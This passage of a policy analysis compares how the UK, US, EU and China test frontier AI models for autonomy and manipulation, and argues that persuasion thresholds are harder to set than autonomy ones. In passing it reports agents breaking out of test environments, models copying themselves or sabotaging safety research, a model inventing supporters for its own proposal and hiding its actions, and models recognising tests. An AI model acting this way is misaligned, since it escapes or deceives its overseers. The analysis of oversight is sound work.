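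Ritchie similarly argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but can't compel the developer to do anything. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new oversight body "with teeth", with rules for the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

Ministers have resisted a law requiring independent tests. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, favoured regulating most AI at the point of use, while AISI gathered evidence on the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan (2026) seemed to shift in September, when he told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". But on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business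 secretary, rejected calls for such a law. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), this was because American and Chinese companies dominate frontier AI, and Britain might lose access to their models if it passed a law alone.

The worry is reasonable, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. But Reynolds's argument is about a law that makes testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and several of the gaps the committee identified could be closed without one. Parliament could require companies to report serious incidents, or protect employees who disclose them, without delaying any release. The EU's experience should also show whether developers withhold models from places that demand access, though its powers are too new for the answer to be clear yet.

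The 17-day interruption is weaker evidence for a British law than it first appears. A legal right of access would have left American companies with conflicting demands from two governments, and they would probably have obeyed their own government. An agreement between the governments would have been more useful. The committee acknowledges that developers of most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and wants an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law.

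There is also a case for keeping AISI a research partner. Companies have given it models with the safety filters switched off. A developer might share less if each finding could lead to a penalty, and its lawyers might start to decide what the testers see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access, support Britain's private testing firms and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think the institute could act as an honest broker because Britain isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

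That plan would suit AISI's research on influence better than its research on autonomy. An experiment on persuasion can use a model that anyone can buy, and its results stay useful after the model's release. A test of whether a model might copy itself or sabotage safety research is most valuable while the developer can still change the model, so AISI needs early access.

One solution would be to separate research from enforcement. Britain already does this in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so that people can speak openly to the investigators. A regulator could demand access to models and stop a release, while AISI advised the regulator and kept its working relationship with the companies. Developers would know that AISI advised the regulator, so they might still be somewhat less candid. This still seems better than leaving AISI's findings without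 consequences or turning its researchers into inspectors.

### The American centre

CAISI's authority comes from the commerce secretary, who made it the technology industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and other developers have followed. The centre has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and its priorities are hacking and weapons, not autonomy or manipulation.

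A House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a later secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it wouldn't in itself oblige any company to cooperate.

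In November, 26 members of the House founded a group on AI safety, citing the agents that had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the members were Republicans, because the White House firmly opposed regulating AI.

The US government has more influence over AI companies than the absence of a law suggests. The White House interrupted AISI's access to American models without needing a statute. Companies that depend on federal contracts, export decisions and goodwill have good reasons to agree to the government's requests. But the government publishes no criteria for such informal pressure, and outsiders can't easily tell what a company agreed to or why.

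### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China has paid particular attention to emotional influence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from designing services to addict users or replace human company. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

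The draft also required providers to assess the safety of such a service when they launched it, changed it substantially, or reached either a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They would send a report of the assessment to the regulator's provincial office. The report would include how long people used the service and how the provider recognised and helped users in danger.

This is closer to monitoring a product than to testing a model. That makes sense for attachment, since people's feelings about a chatbot can change over weeks of use. But usage time is a crude measure of dependence, since someone may spend hours with a chatbot because it is useful. A company that assesses itself also has an incentive to explain heavy use that way.

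The draft said little about autonomy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for it, but its risk "zones" are a research framework, not a legal limit.

### The four systems compared

| | Legal basis | Access to models | Autonomy and manipulation | Publication | What a bad result can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | The Commission can demand it | Developers must assess both, and the AI Office is paying for tests of both | Developers publish summaries when needed to reduce risks | Required safeguards, restriction, recall or fines |
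| UK | None for frontier testing | By agreement | AISI tests both | AISI publishes many results but withholds sensitive data | Advice to the developer and ministers |
| US | No statute; the commerce secretary's mandate | By agreement | Neither is a main priority, apart from foreign influence | CAISI publishes some evaluations | Nothing binding, though the government can apply informal pressure |
| China (draft rules of December 2025) | Rules for human-like chatbots | Providers assess themselves | Emotional manipulation and dependence | Reports go to the regulator | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

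The EU has the strongest legal powers, and Britain has published the most evidence. EU officials could use British findings to decide what to investigate, but they would still have to show that a particular company had broken a specific rule.

### Why a threshold for manipulation is harder to set

A threshold is a result at which a company or government has agreed in advance to act. The British committee's list of gaps begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and the EU code lets companies set their own thresholds. Companies also differ on which risks to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

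For autonomy, a regulator can at least name an event that should not happen, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission, and a program can check whether it has happened. Almost no ordinary user needs a model to do this, so a limit near zero would do society little harm. Thresholds for automated AI research are less clear because companies want that ability, but testers can still identify which tasks a model completes without help.

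It is hard to set a limit on how persuasive an AI model may be. Doctors, teachers and advertisers all change what people do, and a model that never influenced anyone would be useless, so the limit cannot be zero. A limit at the level of a human expert would catch models that may be doing little harm, since AI is already more persuasive than elite debaters in typed conversation but has not visibly transformed politics. A higher limit would be arbitrary, because nobody knows at what point the effect becomes dangerous.

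The size of a model's effect on people's decisions does not show whether the influence was fair. A regulator who limited only the size of the effect would give developers a reason to make their models worse at explaining things.

The result also depends heavily on the test. Under a limit of 15 percentage points, GPT-4.1 would have counted as either safe or unsafe, depending on which of two instructions Chen and colleagues gave it. Measurements of autonomy have this problem too, but it matters less because time horizons have been growing so fast. At a doubling time of 109 days, an error of 55%, the amount by which METR revised GPT-5's horizon, would shift the date when models crossed a limit by only about ten weeks. Persuasive effects have shown no comparable steady growth, so whether a model ever exceeds the limit could depend on the choice of test.

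Trials near a limit also need many people. Suppose the limit is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the model's true effect is 11, and answers have a spread of 15 points after allowing for people's earlier opinions. To get a margin of error as small as the one-point difference, testers would need

n = 2 × (1.96 × 15 / 1)² ≈ 1,700 people in each group

and about twice as many to detect the difference reliably. That would cover one instruction, on one set of issues, in one country.

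Even a precise result would leave out how many people the model reaches. A rough formula for its effect on a vote is

votes changed = people reached × average effect × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

A model's total effect on votes depends on how many people use it as well as how persuasive it is, so testing the model alone cannot measure that effect. If the whole effect lasts, a model that shifts 12% of its 10,000 users changes 1,200 votes, while one that shifts 1% of ten million users changes 100,000. The number of users depends on the product and its owner, and can change after the test.

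Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Voters might broadly agree that no model should copy itself out of its developer's control, but they are less likely to agree on how much a chatbot may influence people's views on immigration.

Regulation at the point of use, which British ministers prefer for most AI, therefore suits persuasion better than autonomy. A regulator can ban hidden aims, require chatbots to be labelled as AI, or set stricter rules for products that give financial advice, all without choosing a number of points. A model may escape its developer's control before it has any users, in which case rules about its use would come too late.

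Some kinds of manipulation do suit a threshold, because the ideal rate is zero. Examples are an agent inventing supporters for its own proposal, as Mythos 5 did, or concealing what it has done when challenged. Testers would not first have to settle how persuasive a model should be. They could count how often it does these things without being asked, and a developer could commit to delaying release if the rate in a demanding set of scenarios was above, for example, one in 1,000. Showing that the rate was below that limit would take about 3,000 runs with no such behaviour, and the result might still be misleading if the model recognised the test.
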